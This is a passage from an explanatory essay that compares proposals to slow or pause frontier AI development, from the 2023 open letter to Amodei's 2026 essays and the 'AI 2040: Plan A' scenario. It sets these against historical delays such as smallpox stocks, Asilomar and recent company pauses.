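The best-known early proposal, an open letter in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months so that they could agree on safety rules. None of the leading laboratories paused. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign. Amodei now says that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or attack computers effectively. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded a rival AI company the same year.

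By 2026 some of the people building AI systems were asking for a slowdown. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

Amodei had a modest delay in mind. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well. Bostrom gives a similar reason for a short pause late in development, when researchers have capable systems to study. Amodei also wanted outside evaluators in each company, limits agreed among companies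 in democratic countries, and coordination with China.

The AI Futures Project asks for much more time. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing. The aim is to prevent dangerously powerful AI until people are highly confident they know how to build it safely. He doesn't think that is only a year or two away.

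| Proposal | Length | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least 6 months | Shared safety rules |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | 60 to 90 days for each new model | Stopping AI from rapidly improving itself |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A year or two | Alignment, testing and understanding how models work |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | About 14 years | Learning how to build superintelligence safely |

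Amodei and Lifland mostly disagree about how fast safety research can go. If a year or two is enough, a slowdown could fit within, or nearly within, the lead that American companies hold. If it takes a decade, it would be too risky for any country to wait alone. None of the proposals in the table sets aside time to work out what humanity should value. Plan A would leave 14 years in which people could do so, but its success depends on engineers learning to control superintelligence, which they could do before moral philosophers agree.

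### Rivals and governments

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits in the meantime. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Those figures make his own proposal difficult. If American companies slowed down by a year or two and Chinese companies did not, the American lead would disappear. Amodei proposes restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, so that China slows down too. Lifland starts from the same lead but concludes that only an agreement with China can provide enough time. No company or country can carry out either plan alone, because export controls depend on how well governments enforce them,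 and a treaty depends on each side being able to check what the other's computers are doing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But he objects to Amodei's belief that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices. He argues that a company has to race to stay in the lead, which encourages others to race too. He considers even the highest current standard "woefully inadequate".

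The American government has been reluctant to slow anything down. In September 2026 press reports quoted President Trump as promising never to "stifle" AI, days after he said the country would not put on the brakes. The White House then agreed an accord on superintelligence with leading companies, but it is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. Companies might also break the law by agreeing among themselves to slow down, since governments usually forbid competitors from jointly limiting what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would therefore need government support.

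Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system could become. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline is far from a treaty that would hold back superintelligence for 14 years, but arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union also began with small agreements, including a hotline in 1963.

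### What made the delays possible

| Case | Length | Who decided | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox stocks | Over 30 years | Governments | Nothing so far |
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to the guidelines | Scientists, then NIH | Agreed safety rules |
| Heritable genome editing | 5 years proposed, then 10 | No worldwide decision | Never formally began |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 2 weeks | The company | Stronger security and monitoring |
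| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | The company | Repairs after tests by AI agents |
| Anthropic's next model | At least 6 weeks | The company | Still running in early December 2026 |

The destruction of the remaining smallpox samples has been delayed so long partly because the countries that wanted the delay also held the samples. They only had to do nothing, and nobody else could destroy the samples. By contrast, a ban on settling other galaxies would require everyone able to launch a probe to refrain, and one launch would end the delay.

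The biologists of 1974 needed everyone to refrain, and they succeeded for a short time because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of the scientists knew each other, and NIH could withhold money. The scientists also knew that a meeting was coming within months. Genome editing involves more people in more countries, and apart from the law, the main restraint is that few parents would gain much from it.

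AI companies had the strongest reasons to continue, yet they stopped some of their work without a treaty or a world government. Most of these pauses came after an accident and lasted no longer than the company thought it needed to repair the damage. A company with rivals a few months behind can pause for two weeks, but probably not for two years. None of the cases required anything like the global control of everyday life that Hanson feared, because each delay covered only a few specific acts.

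People spent most of these delays on safety. The companies repaired their networks, the smallpox researchers developed drugs, and the biologists at Asilomar designed containment. That work belongs more to the first step of Ord's plan, making humanity secure, than to the reflection meant to follow. The residents of Cambridge came closest to deliberating about what their community should accept, and they needed only about half a year.

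None of these delays is close to the 10,000 years MacAskill proposed, which is about 700 times as long as the wait in Plan A, more than 300 times as long as the smallpox delay, and about 330,000 times as long as OpenAI's pause in September. The smallpox record is also weak evidence about whether an agreement could last for millennia. If the yearly chance of a break is constant, 31 years without a break are compatible with a chance as high as 9 per cent a year. At that rate, an agreement would last about 11 years on average. Showing with the same confidence that the chance was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years of unbroken delay, or a thousand separate agreements that had each lasted 30 years.
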